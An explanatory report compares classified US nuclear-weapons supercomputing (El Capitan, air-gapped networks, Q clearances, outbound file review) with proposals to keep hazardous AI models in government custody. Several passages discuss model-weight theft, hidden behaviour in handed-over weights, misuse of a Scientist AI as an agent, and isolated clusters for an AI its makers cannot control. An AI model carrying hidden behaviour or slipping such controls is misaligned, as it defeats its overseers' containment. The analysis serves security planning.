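# Classified nuclear weapons supercomputing as a precedent for hosting hazardous AI models

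## What are the classified weapons computers, and why compare them with a home for dangerous AI?

The United States uses supercomputers to help maintain its nuclear weapons. These machines are not connected to the internet, and only vetted people may use them. They belong to Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), a programme of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Three weapons laboratories share them: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The programs they run, known as weapons codes, simulate the physics and engineering of a nuclear weapon. For about thirty years, the laboratories have had to let some people use dangerous scientific knowledge every day while keeping it from everyone else. Several writers and officials now want the government to do something similar with the most dangerous artificial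 intelligence (AI) models.

### How simulation took the place of testing

Until 1992, computers played a supporting role in weapon design. A designer used a code to develop a concept and look for trends, and then the laboratory exploded the device underground, often several times, to cover the conditions the weapon might meet in service. These explosions would also reveal errors in the code. According to the Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments*, an anniversary history of ASC, the tests let designers get by with relatively simple calculations.

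The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, a year after the Soviet Union collapsed, but kept its weapons. Their designers had expected to replace each type after about 25 years. Now the laboratories had to maintain the old ones for much longer and report on their condition every year without detonating any. To do this, the government set up stockpile stewardship, a programme that relies on simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and data from past tests. Few people at the time were sure it would work.

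The laboratories were also poorly equipped to try. McCoy, Clouse and Neely, who ran weapons computing at Livermore one after another, recall in *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995* that the staff of the laboratory's computing centre fell from 225 in 1989 to 132 in 1992. Dave Nowak, the first head of Livermore's programme to rebuild weapons computing, once showed the laboratory's senior managers a slide ranking its computing power slightly below Finland's.

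This led to the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) in the mid-1990s. In 1995 it set a target of running a first three-dimensional simulation of a complete weapon system within ten years, on a machine that could do 100 trillion calculations a second. The third dimension matters because a two-dimensional code has to assume that the object is symmetrical, and an ageing or damaged weapon may not be. Livermore met the target in 2005, but did not show that routine three-dimensional work was possible until around 2019. McCoy and colleagues expected it to become standard practice in 2025 on El Capitan, the laboratory's newest large machine. The initiative later became a permanent programme called ASC, with its original organisation largely intact.

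In outline, a weapons code divides the weapon into a mesh of small cells and calculates, in tiny time steps, how the contents of each cell move, heat up and react. A full calculation has to follow several processes at once, including the flow of material under enormous pressure, turbulence and thermonuclear burn, which is why the laboratories speak of "multiphysics" codes. Because equations alone are not enough, the codes also use measured properties of materials, and developers check the results against experiments and the records of old underground tests. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *High Performance Computing*, the codes "describe what the nation knows about how nuclear weapons function". A weapons code therefore contains much of the secret knowledge about these weapons, in a form that a computer can run.

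Of the three laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia does most of the engineering around it. On the B61-12, a modernised gravity bomb that replaces nearly all the older versions of the B61, Los Alamos used its codes to support the new design without an underground test. Sandia's SIERRA codes helped engineers analyse tests of impact, vibration and extreme temperature. The designers had to fit the bomb to the F-35 fighter before that aircraft was available, so they relied on simulation, and later flight tests confirmed the results. Livermore manages the equivalent work on the W80-4, a warhead for a new cruise missile. These accounts come from the Department of Energy's own history, which may be favourable to the department, but they do establish that people at several sites need the codes every day. Staff at any of the three laboratories can use the largest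 machines at the other two.

### Model weights, and why a model that only answers can be hazardous

A hazardous AI model is also a file. It contains billions of numbers, called model weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. Training can be very expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that although the file may run to terabytes, copying it is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, with or without its developer's safety filters.

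A file containing an AI model resembles a weapons code because both hold expensive knowledge in a form that a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. This comparison is an inference, since the people who call for government custody of AI do not base their case on weapons codes. It is also limited, because an outsider who stole a weapons code would need considerable expertise to set up a problem for it and interpret the output, whereas a conversational AI model takes questions in ordinary language and can explain its answers. A stolen copy of the model may therefore be useful to many more people.

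Many fears about advanced AI concern agents, systems that pursue goals and act on the world by themselves. But the best-known design for a purely scientific model, with no goals and no power to act, suggests that such a model may need special housing too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this design, called a Scientist AI. It has two parts: a world model, which generates theories to explain the data it has seen, and an inference machine, which estimates how probable each answer to a question is, given those theories. The developers would train it to explain and predict, never to achieve anything. They would also have it state its uncertainty, so that users can tell a firm result from a guess. The researchers hope that it would speed up research, in medicine for instance, and that it could screen the actions of riskier AI agents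 before they take effect.

The whole design is meant to prevent one danger, people losing control of an AI that has its own aims. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is not enough to prevent misuse. A bad actor, they write, could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to reach some goal, "for example how to build a dangerous new weapon", and then feeding it the results of each action so that it can advise on the next. Their remedies are technical guardrails derived from the Scientist AI itself, security measures around its use, and law and regulation. They do not specify the security measures in that passage.

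Their main concern there is the loop, in which the model steers events through a person who does what it suggests. For weapons, the danger may start earlier. If the model's first answer is a workable recipe, no loop is needed, because a person already has the goal and can carry out the steps. Scientific models are valued for their accuracy, which makes this danger worse. Guardrails help only while whoever runs the model leaves them on, and a thief would have no reason to. So even a model without goals has two things that need protecting, its weights and its answers, and a classified computing centre already deals with both.

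### Who wants such models in government hands

The simplest version of the proposal is that the government should keep the most hazardous models at closed sites, on computers not connected to the internet, and let only cleared people with a good reason query them. Its supporters reached the idea in different ways, and most want a slightly different version of it.

The nearest match is Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Security Level 5 is the highest of five levels for protecting model weights and means protection against the most capable states. Nevo wants the Departments of Defense and Energy and the government's AI standards centre to study whether a data centre at this level is feasible. The government would then build small prototypes that can run models but not train them from scratch. Among other uses, the prototypes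 would serve as "emergency" secure facilities for models found after training to be critical to protect. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Nevo's reasons are economic. A company whose model is stolen or sabotaged bears only a fraction of the harm, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. This is a good argument that companies left alone will protect their models too little, but a weaker one for government custody, because a legal duty to secure private data centres would also address the problem. Nevo leaves open whether government agencies or industry would use the new security tools, and the aim for now is to have the option ready.

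Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He asks for data centres with no outside connection, guarded like the most secure military bases, although his own list of state hackers' successes includes a breach of an atomic weapons programme that had no outside connection. Researchers would work in sealed rooms after extreme vetting, and the same rules would cover both the machines that train the models and those that answer users' questions. He also wants an isolated cluster as a first line of defence against an AI that its makers cannot control. He argues that only the state can vet employees that thoroughly, threaten them with prison for leaks, and draw on the experience of its own spies. His support for the claim that private effort would fail is thin: one unnamed security expert thought that China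 could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme if it made this its top priority. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that the government will end up running the development of AGI, which is far more than storing a few dangerous models.

Washington has taken some steps in this direction, though mostly for other purposes. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of very large models to give a Department of Energy testing programme materials on request, including weights, or face a fine of at least a million dollars a day. The department would run classified tests, recommend ways to contain dangerous systems and draw up options for Congress, "including potential nationalization". The bill would therefore let the department examine the weights and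 leave permanent custody as a later possibility.

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government jobs, reports that a presidential memorandum of mid-2026 gives the Secretary of Energy a part in planning the computing power that national security agencies need, including new high-security computing facilities. The guide also names the three weapons laboratories as possible sites for classified testing of AI models, because they already have closed facilities and experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The stated purpose of the new facilities is to let the government use AI, but they could also hold a hazardous model.

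Officials now often compare AI to the bomb, but these comparisons support the proposal less than one might expect. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said in June 2026 that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the leading models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". But in that speech, published by the agency as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, he urged the CIA to adopt AI faster and take "smart risks", and did not call for the models to be locked up. Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, was also describing a race when he spoke of a second Manhattan Project in 2025. At the other end of politics, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs. His argument is about who owns the companies, and public ownership would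 be compatible with very open access.

### Who opposes it

Critics mostly attack government control of AI in general, or the nuclear comparison behind it, and few address the narrower idea of a closed site for a handful of models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every big change in information technology brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. This is fair as history, but it does not settle whether a model that could guide someone through making a weapon is comparable to earlier information technologies.

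*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects more specifically that the government has never needed to nationalise jet engines or electricity, though both are essential to a B-2 bomber. The government keeps the last few steps secret, and nobody can build the aircraft without them. The objection holds for AI if a general model becomes hazardous only after someone trains it further on secret weapons data, because the government then needs to isolate only that final version. It doesn't hold if the general model is already hazardous when it leaves the company, because then there is no harmless earlier version to leave open.

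Staffing is another difficulty. Anyone who works at such a site needs a clearance, and AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, which could make many of them hard to clear. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told the magazine that top engineers ordered to move to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Nevo replied that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply to small groups. That argument is stronger for a site that stores and runs finished models than for one that has to develop new ones.

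Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. A president who orders a launch kills directly, whereas the head of an AI company releases a product and the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to that public release. If the danger comes from release, a closed site addresses it at the source, but gives up the wide use for which companies build these models.

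Congress is currently more interested in stopping releases than in storing weights. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills as of early December. All would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. But a blocked model's weights would stay on the servers of the company that trained it unless someone deleted or moved them.

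### Why ASC is the better comparison

None of these supporters bases their argument on ASC. Nevo draws on how the national laboratories are run, while AI Frontiers opens with Los Alamos in 1943, a secret town with fences and cover stories. The case for looking at the weapons computers instead is an inference from the kind of work they do. ASC has had to guard software for three decades while scientists kept using and improving it. The keepers of a hazardous model would face a task much closer to that than to the Manhattan Project, which lasted a few years and ended in a physical object.

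The comparison is imperfect. The government paid for the weapons codes and has always kept them secret, while private companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them. A good scientific model would also be useful to hospitals and universities, whereas a weapons code has one customer. Even so, in 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory installed an OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer and announced that the machine would move to a classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it.

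## How does a weapons code run on a machine cut off from the internet?

A weapons supercomputer starts out on an open network. The laboratory installs it, tests it and lets scientists use it for unclassified research, sometimes for many months, before moving it permanently to a classified network. Livermore did this with two of its largest machines, Sequoia in 2013 and El Capitan in 2025.

### From the open side to the classified side

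IBM delivered Sequoia in 2011. It could do about 20 quadrillion calculations a second and topped the world ranking of supercomputers in June 2012. Its 96 racks drew 8 megawatts, about as much as several thousand homes. For many months of 2012 it stayed on Livermore's unclassified network while staff got it working and scientists ran early research problems. McCoy and colleagues recall that technicians once saw reddish water flowing through the racks and had to shut the machine down immediately. The supplier had sprayed the cooling pumps with too much red paint, which was flaking off, and flushing the system took weeks. Faults like this are probably one reason to start on an unclassified network, because a manufacturer's engineers can examine a machine more freely before it holds classified data.

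In April 2013 the NNSA announced that Sequoia had moved to classified work. From then on, only ASC used it (Johnston, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*, 2013). Livermore shut it down on 31 January 2020 and spent the next few months taking it apart to make room for El Capitan (HPCwire, 2020).

El Capitan, a $600 million machine, can do 2.79 quintillion calculations a second at its peak, over 22 times as many as Livermore's previous flagship, Sierra, according to Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024). Its 87 racks weigh 1.3 million pounds and draw 30 megawatts, according to Slashdot's *US Unveils El Capitan, World's Fastest Supercomputer, For Classified Tasks*. Livermore first had to expand the building's power and cooling, a project budgeted at $100 million.

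The manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), began delivering the processors in March 2024, and Livermore accepted the finished machine in October. Between those dates, the first users connected over the open network. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes the tests that the laboratory required before the machine could join the classified systems. The tests included running at least three unclassified ASC programs. One of these, Ares, simulated an instability between two fluids on a mesh of 97.5 billion cells. It ran four times as fast as on Sierra, with half as many nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer).

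A laboratory can test the whole machine, and some of its physics programs, on harmless problems in the open. Less open testing would probably be possible with a hazardous AI model. Engineers could check the hardware with a harmless model, but they could study the dangerous one only behind the air gap.

Livermore dedicated El Capitan in January 2025, while it was still on the unclassified side. A ServeTheHome reporter was allowed to carry a phone among the racks that day, which is normally forbidden (*They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer*, 2025). On 13 March, *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025) told users that the move to the classified side would begin four days later. The main file system would start empty: "no data preserved, plan accordingly". A few friendly users would check that everything still worked, the three laboratories would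 adapt their codes, and regular production would follow in September.

Moving El Capitan to classified work changes which networks, storage and users it serves. The racks did not have to go to another site, since El Capitan and its unclassified sibling stand in the same data centre. Returning the machine to open use would be much harder, because a disk that has held secret data remains secret until someone wipes or destroys it. Sequoia, an earlier machine, had 55 petabytes of disk. El Capitan also has storage units, which HPE calls Rabbits, inside the machine close to the processors. The laboratory would have to show that nothing secret remained on any of El Capitan's storage.

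### A smaller twin for open work

After the large machine moves to the classified side, scientists without classified access still need a computer, so Livermore also buys a smaller machine of the same design and keeps it for unclassified work. Sequoia's counterpart, Vulcan, was a quarter of its size. Before Sequoia moved, staff briefly joined the two so that scientists could run the largest possible unclassified problems.

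Livermore planned El Capitan's smaller twin, Tuolumne, at 10 to 15 per cent of the larger machine's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*. Tuolumne still ranked tenth in the world when Livermore unveiled the pair. In early 2025 a user could run a job on up to 256 of its nodes for 12 hours, or ask the help desk for more.

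Livermore used to try out different designs on its open side, in case the classified machines proved a poor choice. By the time of Sequoia, its managers were more confident in their choices and preferred identical machines on both sides. McCoy and colleagues give practical reasons for this. A scientist who works on both sides has only one system to learn, and someone who trains on open research can move quickly into weapons work. Identical machines also save staff, since Livermore ran two leading computing environments with about as many people as other large centres needed for one.

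A site for hazardous AI models could presumably copy this arrangement, using a harmless model on the open twin to train staff and develop tools. The twin would have the same hardware but a different model, so tests on it would reveal little about how the hazardous one behaves.

### Machines that could switch sides

Sandia once tried to use one supercomputer for both classified and open work instead of buying two. Its ASCI Red, from the late 1990s, and Red Storm, installed in the winter of 2004, could each divide their processors between a classified ("red") side and an open ("black") side, and operators could change the division later. On Red Storm, a physical gap separated the two sides, and operators could also give the whole machine to either one "with the throw of a few switches", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world's most efficient in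 two of six categories*.

This worked because Red Storm had no hard drives in its processing cabinets. Ordinary computer memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so Sandia could switch processors from one side to the other without carrying secret data across. Switching let anyone with an important problem use the whole machine for a while. R&D World's *Clear Skies for Red Storm* describes a Sandia researcher who finished a year's worth of calculations in a month. In early 2008, Sandia used Red Storm to simulate thousands of ways of hitting a falling satellite that carried toxic fuel, shortly before the United States shot it down.

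Even with the switch, Sandia needed two of everything that stored data. Ballance lists separate red and black clusters for analysing and archiving Red Storm's output. Sandia retired Red Storm in 2012. Switching lets open science use the full machine some of the time. A twin like Tuolumne is only a tenth the size of El Capitan, but open science can use it all the time and nobody has to trust a switch. Switching would also be much harder today because El Capitan has built-in storage.

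### One laboratory, several networks

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory divides its computers into zones according to the data they may hold. The collaboration zone is for ordinary unclassified work, and users can reach most of it from the internet. The restricted zone is also unclassified, despite its name, but it may hold sensitive material such as information on naval reactors, and users can enter it only through a laboratory network. The secure facility may hold information classified up to Secret Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and nuclear material. Livermore calls this facility "physically isolated" from the open, unclassified one. Another classified network holds other national security secrets.

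Even the two unclassified zones are not freely connected. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones* states that nobody may log in to a machine in the restricted zone from one in the collaboration zone. An intruder who breaks into the collaboration zone, which is the most exposed, therefore has no approved path to the restricted zone.

Sandia has a similar division. *Network Operations at Sandia National Laboratories* (Rarick, 2007) lists more than 2,900 machines on the open network, more than 26,000 on the restricted one and more than 3,800 on the classified one. At least 1,100 more classified machines were not connected to any network. So only about one computer in seven was classified, at a laboratory whose main business is nuclear weapons. The figures are old, but they suggest that a weapons laboratory can keep much of its work outside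 its strictest zone.

### Following one calculation

An engineer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who has the necessary clearance and wants to know how an ageing part would affect a weapon needs a workstation on the classified network. Some people have one in their own office. Others use shared offices in Building 453, where the workstations give access to both the classified and the open network, according to the laboratory's *Access Prerequisites*.

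To log in, the engineer types a PIN followed by a code from a small token that produces a new one each time. The same token works on the collaboration zone and the classified network, but each has its own PIN. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory deliberately copies many of its services across the zones. Most of its internal websites have the same address on the collaboration zone and the classified side, so a user who has learned one can find their way around the other.

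The engineer first connects to a login node, which many people share for editing files, compiling programs and launching jobs. The calculation must run on the compute nodes, and it usually has to wait in a queue. On El Capitan, a program called Flux manages this queue. The engineer specifies how many nodes and how much storage the job needs, and Flux chooses which nodes and storage to use. HPE's software then sets up a temporary file system on the nearby Rabbits, where the code can write its output quickly.

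A large simulation may run for a long time, so the code saves its state at intervals and can restart from the last checkpoint if something fails. When the job ends, the software moves the results, which can be enormous, to a large shared file system and frees the Rabbits for the next user. The engineer can analyse the results, turn them into pictures or compare them with old test data without leaving the classified side.

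None of this requires the internet. A scientist could probably consult an AI model in much the same way, with the weights loaded onto the compute nodes and questions sent from the same workstation. Moving anything onto or off the machine is more difficult.

### What may come in and what may go out

Bringing a file into the secure network at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is fairly easy. Any user can get permanent permission with a computer coordinator's approval. The user copies the file to a transfer server on the open side, and within about 15 minutes it crosses an electronic link that carries data only inward and appears on a matching server on the secure side. Very large files go by tape instead. The transfer server refuses connections from outside the laboratory's grounds, even over its private network. But in its guide to the service, the laboratory makes each user responsible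 for guarding against viruses and other hazards in the files.

Moving files out is much more restricted than moving them in. Most users may not send anything from the secure side to the open side. Those who need to must say what kinds of file they want to move, get approval from the head of their division or department, and renew the permission every year. Even then they can send only text files, although a separate procedure exists for images and films.

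Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sets out the steps in its instructions for reviewers:

1. The user places the file in a folder on the secure transfer server and contacts a derivative classifier, a member of staff with authority to decide whether material is classified. It must be someone from the pool that covers the user's field.
2. The reviewer moves the file to an area that the user cannot reach, so that nobody can change it during the review, and reads a copy in a text editor.
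3. A second reviewer confirms the decision.
4. If both judge the file to be unclassified, an operator writes it to tape and carries the tape to the open side, which takes another hour or two. If they reject it, the system deletes the file and overwrites the space it occupied.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has no electronic link for transferring files from the secure side to the open side, so staff walk them across on tape, a practice they call "sneakernet".

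Such a system is commonly called air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet. Files can still cross the gap. Someone at Livermore could download a file from the internet onto an open machine and have it on the secure side 15 minutes later. But without a live connection, no outsider can log in from home, and a hostile program that got in could not receive instructions or send data back over the internet. A person would have to carry the data out, knowingly or not.

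These rules would protect an AI model's weights better than they would control its answers. Reviewers would reject the weights because no person can read the format. A thief could convert them to text, but would then have to get terabytes of digits past two readers. The model's answers are already text, the one format that ordinarily gets through. The reviewers look for classified information, and instructions for growing a dangerous virus might not be classified. A site for hazardous models would therefore need reviewers who check for dangerous information and have expertise in several sciences.

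The light checks on incoming files also matter more for an AI model. A developer would train the model elsewhere and then hand over its weights, along with any flaws or hidden behaviour they contained. Software can scan a file for known viruses, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and be sure what it will do.

### How software gets across

A classified supercomputer depends on a great deal of outside software, including the operating system, the compilers that turn a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, and many open-source packages written by people around the world. Much of this software can update itself on a computer connected to the internet, but on an isolated machine somebody has to bring in each new version.

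Livermore makes this easier by controlling more of the software itself. El Capitan runs a version of Linux that Livermore maintains for all three weapons laboratories. Auten and Epperly report in *The Road to El Capitan* that Livermore's staff handle the packaging, testing and releases, and expect to be able to run the machine for at least ten years. The laboratory also created Spack, an open-source tool that works out which package versions a program needs and installs them. Spack can keep copies of packages it has already built, so users do not have to rebuild them from source code.

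Updates for El Capitan are meant to go first to Hetchy, a small machine with the same kind of hardware, where staff can find out what breaks. This testing matters more than it would at most computing centres because the people who wrote the software cannot connect to El Capitan to repair it.

The transfer service cannot handle folders, so a user bringing in a package with thousands of files has to bundle them into a single archive and unpack it on the other side. The service also replaces hyphens and spaces in file names with underscores, which breaks some programs. Each zone at Livermore has its own copy of GitLab, a system for tracking changes to code, so a correction made in one zone does not reach the others until someone transfers it.

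Reporting a fault to the manufacturer is harder than installing the repair, because the manufacturer's engineers may not be able to see the code that caused it. Auten and Epperly quote John Gyllenhaal, the head of Livermore's compiler team, as saying that "large-scale codes often break compilers", and note that staff must handle such bugs carefully on classified systems when a manufacturer is involved. Staff could write a short, harmless program that produces the same fault and let the engineers study it on an open machine such as Tuolumne. This could be difficult with an AI model, because a fault may appear only in the model itself, or only in answer to a dangerous question.

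### Three laboratories on one closed network

Los Alamos and Sandia have their main sites in New Mexico, about a thousand miles from El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, but their staff can use it remotely. A Los Alamos user logs in to a classified machine at Los Alamos, obtains a temporary electronic credential and connects to Livermore without typing another password. Livermore users can reach Crossroads and Tycho, two classified machines at Los Alamos, in the same way. Each laboratory also has a group of computers for sending large files to the others.

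The lines between the laboratories run outside their fences. Rarick's 2007 map of the ASC network shows links from Qwest, a commercial telephone company, that carried 10 billion bits a second between New Mexico and California. An encryptor at each site scrambled outgoing data and unscrambled incoming data. Under a Los Alamos National Laboratory building standard, a classified line that leaves a secure area must have encryption equipment approved by the National Security Agency or run through a specially protected channel. Encryption therefore lets nuclear weapons data travel through a telephone company's cables in a form that should be useless to anyone who taps them.

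The isolated unit is a closed network that spans several sites, and its security depends on all of them. The NNSA has tried for years to extend and simplify it. In 2000 it started work on the Enterprise Secure Network, which was supposed to carry all its classified traffic, including supercomputer traffic. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management of the National Nuclear Security Administration's Classified Enterprise Secure Network Project* (2009) found that the agency had spent at least $153 million, although an official had reported about $60 million, and that the network had become fully operational three years late. The network also lacked the capacity for supercomputer traffic, so the agency had to keep a separate one. According to the project's own plan, separate networks would weaken security by adding complexity. The NNSA accepted the auditors' recommendations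 but disputed several of their conclusions.

By 2011 the new network had spread to about 20 sites, including weapons plants, a White House science office and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, according to Brown (2011), in *The NNSA Enterprise Secure Network*. Users in Britain could not enter the American sites. They could only collect reviewer-approved files from an intermediate server, and staff then carried the data to Britain's own computers on portable media. A second gateway, due that year, would exchange email and files with the Pentagon's secret network and allow some web browsing on it.

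The latest extension is a cloud service set up with Amazon Web Services, which the NNSA (2026) announced in June 2026 as the first authorised to process Secret Restricted Data across the whole weapons enterprise. It is meant to connect laboratories, plants and other sites so they can work together in real time. It will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

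Sharing of this kind is useful for weapons work because the people who design, build and assess a part work in different places. It is less clearly suited to a hazardous AI model. Every site on the network adds users and equipment that have to be trusted, and a model with only a few dozen approved users may not need to be accessible from many sites. Sandia's standalone machines are an older and simpler alternative. A model on a computer with no network connection would be safer from intruders elsewhere in the system, but its users would have to travel to it.

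## Who may use the machines, and how is need to know enforced?

An air gap keeps outsiders away from a weapons code. Inside the closed network, the laboratories depend on rules about who may see which information. To open a secret file, a person must have a clearance, which is an official finding, after a background check, that they are trustworthy. They must also have a "need to know", meaning their work requires that particular information.

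### Secret from the moment it exists

Officials classify most U.S. government secrets under a presidential order, but nuclear secrets have their own law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and created the category of Restricted Data. The Act kept the strict secrecy of the wartime Manhattan Project, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

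The current definition of Restricted Data comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. As reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers all information on the "design, manufacture, or use of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only information that the government has declassified. The Act itself uses the phrase "all data", which has led to the view that nuclear information is "born classified", even when nobody in government produced it, according to the encyclopaedia article *Restricted Data*. On that view, a weapon design that a physicist worked out alone at home would be classified as soon as it existed.

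The government has to act before it can release any data. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* (Counsel Stack) requires the Atomic Energy Commission, whose duties here have passed to the Department of Energy, to determine from time to time which data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

If the "born classified" view is right, it should also apply to a weapon design that an AI model works out, whoever asked the question. This is an inference, since Congress wrote the law long before such models existed. The view would cover only nuclear answers, so a site would need another legal basis for keeping a model's other dangerous answers secret.

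### Getting a Q clearance

The Department of Energy has its own two clearances, Q and L. Its order *Personnel Security* (2022) allows L holders access to Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, the lowest of three, and Q holders access at the Secret and Top Secret levels too. The weapons computers hold Secret Restricted Data, so their users need a Q, and Livermore does not accept requests for classified accounts from people without one.

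People with military clearances can see weapon data too, but they need extra briefings. Under the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), which took effect in August, a Q clearance covers both Restricted Data and information on how a bomb or warhead works or how its parts are designed, but someone with a Top Secret clearance needs a separate briefing for each.

An employer must request the clearance and justify it. Applicants must be at least 18 and US citizens. They fill in a long questionnaire about their lives, and an authorised agency investigates them. A trained federal employee then weighs the findings against national guidelines. The contractors that run the weapons laboratories cannot make the final decision. If the investigation finds nothing of concern, the department must grant the clearance.

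If concerns arise, officials can send written questions, interview the applicant, ask for a credit report or arrange a mental health evaluation. They can also consult counterintelligence staff about foreign connections or unexplained wealth. An applicant whose case still looks doubtful is entitled to a formal review under a regulation that the Department of Energy (2024) updated. Automated checks of government and commercial databases continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. When someone no longer needs access, the employer has three working days to report this, and the security office has three more to withdraw the clearance.

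The citizenship requirement is one of two rules here that would cause trouble at a site for hazardous AI models. The department can give a foreigner limited access, but only in rare cases where the skill is unusual, the need is urgent and no qualified citizen is available. Access to weapon data also requires an agreement with the person's country. Most AI researchers who are not US citizens would therefore be ineligible. Foreign-born researchers who have become citizens could apply, and the department does not treat dual citizenship alone as a warning sign.

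The Department of Energy also bars managers from requesting clearances to build up a reserve of cleared staff or to prepare for unspecified work. Nevo's "emergency" facilities, which would stand ready for a model that turned out to be dangerous, would need such a reserve. The department can grant temporary access in urgent cases, and the weapons laboratories could lend people who already have Q clearances, but few of them are likely to be specialists in the model concerned.

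### How many people, and how long they wait

The NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites employ about 60,000 people, according to the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal year 2027. Some of them do not need a Q clearance, and some people elsewhere have one, so the figure only roughly indicates how many people could see secrets if a Q clearance were enough.

A Q clearance requires the same depth of investigation as a Top Secret clearance. In fiscal year 2024, the Department of Energy's Top Secret cases averaged 144 to 174 days, depending on the quarter, and its Secret cases averaged 82 to 98, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. In the first half of fiscal year 2025, the department got slightly faster at deciding cases after the investigation was over, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy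 Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025).

Waits are longer for employees of defence contractors. Their Top Secret cases took 227 days in the last quarter of 2025, again excluding the slowest tenth, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). But by the end of 2025 the main investigating agency had cut its backlog by 56 per cent in less than a year, to about 117,000 cases, according to the *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a government progress report.

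All these figures are somewhat suspect. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more, mostly because agencies had calculated the times incorrectly. Still, a Q clearance applicant will probably wait five or six months, which is a long time in AI development.

### The Sigma categories

Access to some weapon data requires more than a Q clearance and an ordinary need to know. The department puts these data in compartments called Sigma categories, each with its own access list. It abolished ten of these categories in 2011, and in August 2026 it abolished Sigma 18, which had covered complete weapon designs and the weapons codes.

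The codes that run on El Capitan no longer have their own compartment. They are still Restricted Data, and users still need a Q clearance and a need to know. The Department of Energy did not give a reason in the order that made the change.

Three categories remain. Sigma 14 covers ways someone might disable an American weapon or set it off without permission. Sigma 15 covers the devices that prevent unauthorised use. Sigma 20 covers designs for crude improvised nuclear devices and falls under the department's counterterrorism rules.

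Sigma 20, the compartment for crude bombs, still exists, but the one for advanced codes was dropped, probably because far more people could use a crude design than a weapons code. If that is the reason, Sigma 20 is the closest existing match for the answers of a hazardous AI model.

The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) requires two checks for access to Sigma 14 and 15 data. A coordinator at each site first decides whether a person's job requires access to the category. The person may then see or discuss a particular item only if they have a specific need to know about it, and whoever sends the item must check that they do. Sigma data may not go onto the Pentagon's secret network, even though the NNSA's classified network has a gateway to it.

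### From a clearance to an open file

Under the Department of Energy's personnel order, nobody gets to see secret information "solely by virtue of the individual's office, position, or security clearance". This applies even to members of Congress, who do not need a background check. On a network that holds weapon data, the computers must also enforce this rule by limiting each person to the specific information they need.

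*New Account Setup*, a guide from Livermore's computing centre, explains that employees first request a classified authorisation suited to their part of the organisation. The laboratory manages these authorisations annually. Employees then request an account on a particular machine and collect their first password in person. Users at other sites receive their first password by post.

Visitors from other weapons sites have needed a sponsor. Livermore Computing's *SecureNet Classified Guest Account Request Form Instructions*, last updated in 2014, required a signature from the visitor's supervisor and the name of a contact at the host site who could authorise the account. Visitors were also asked to list their Sigma categories, or to put "don't know", so the host would have had to check elsewhere.

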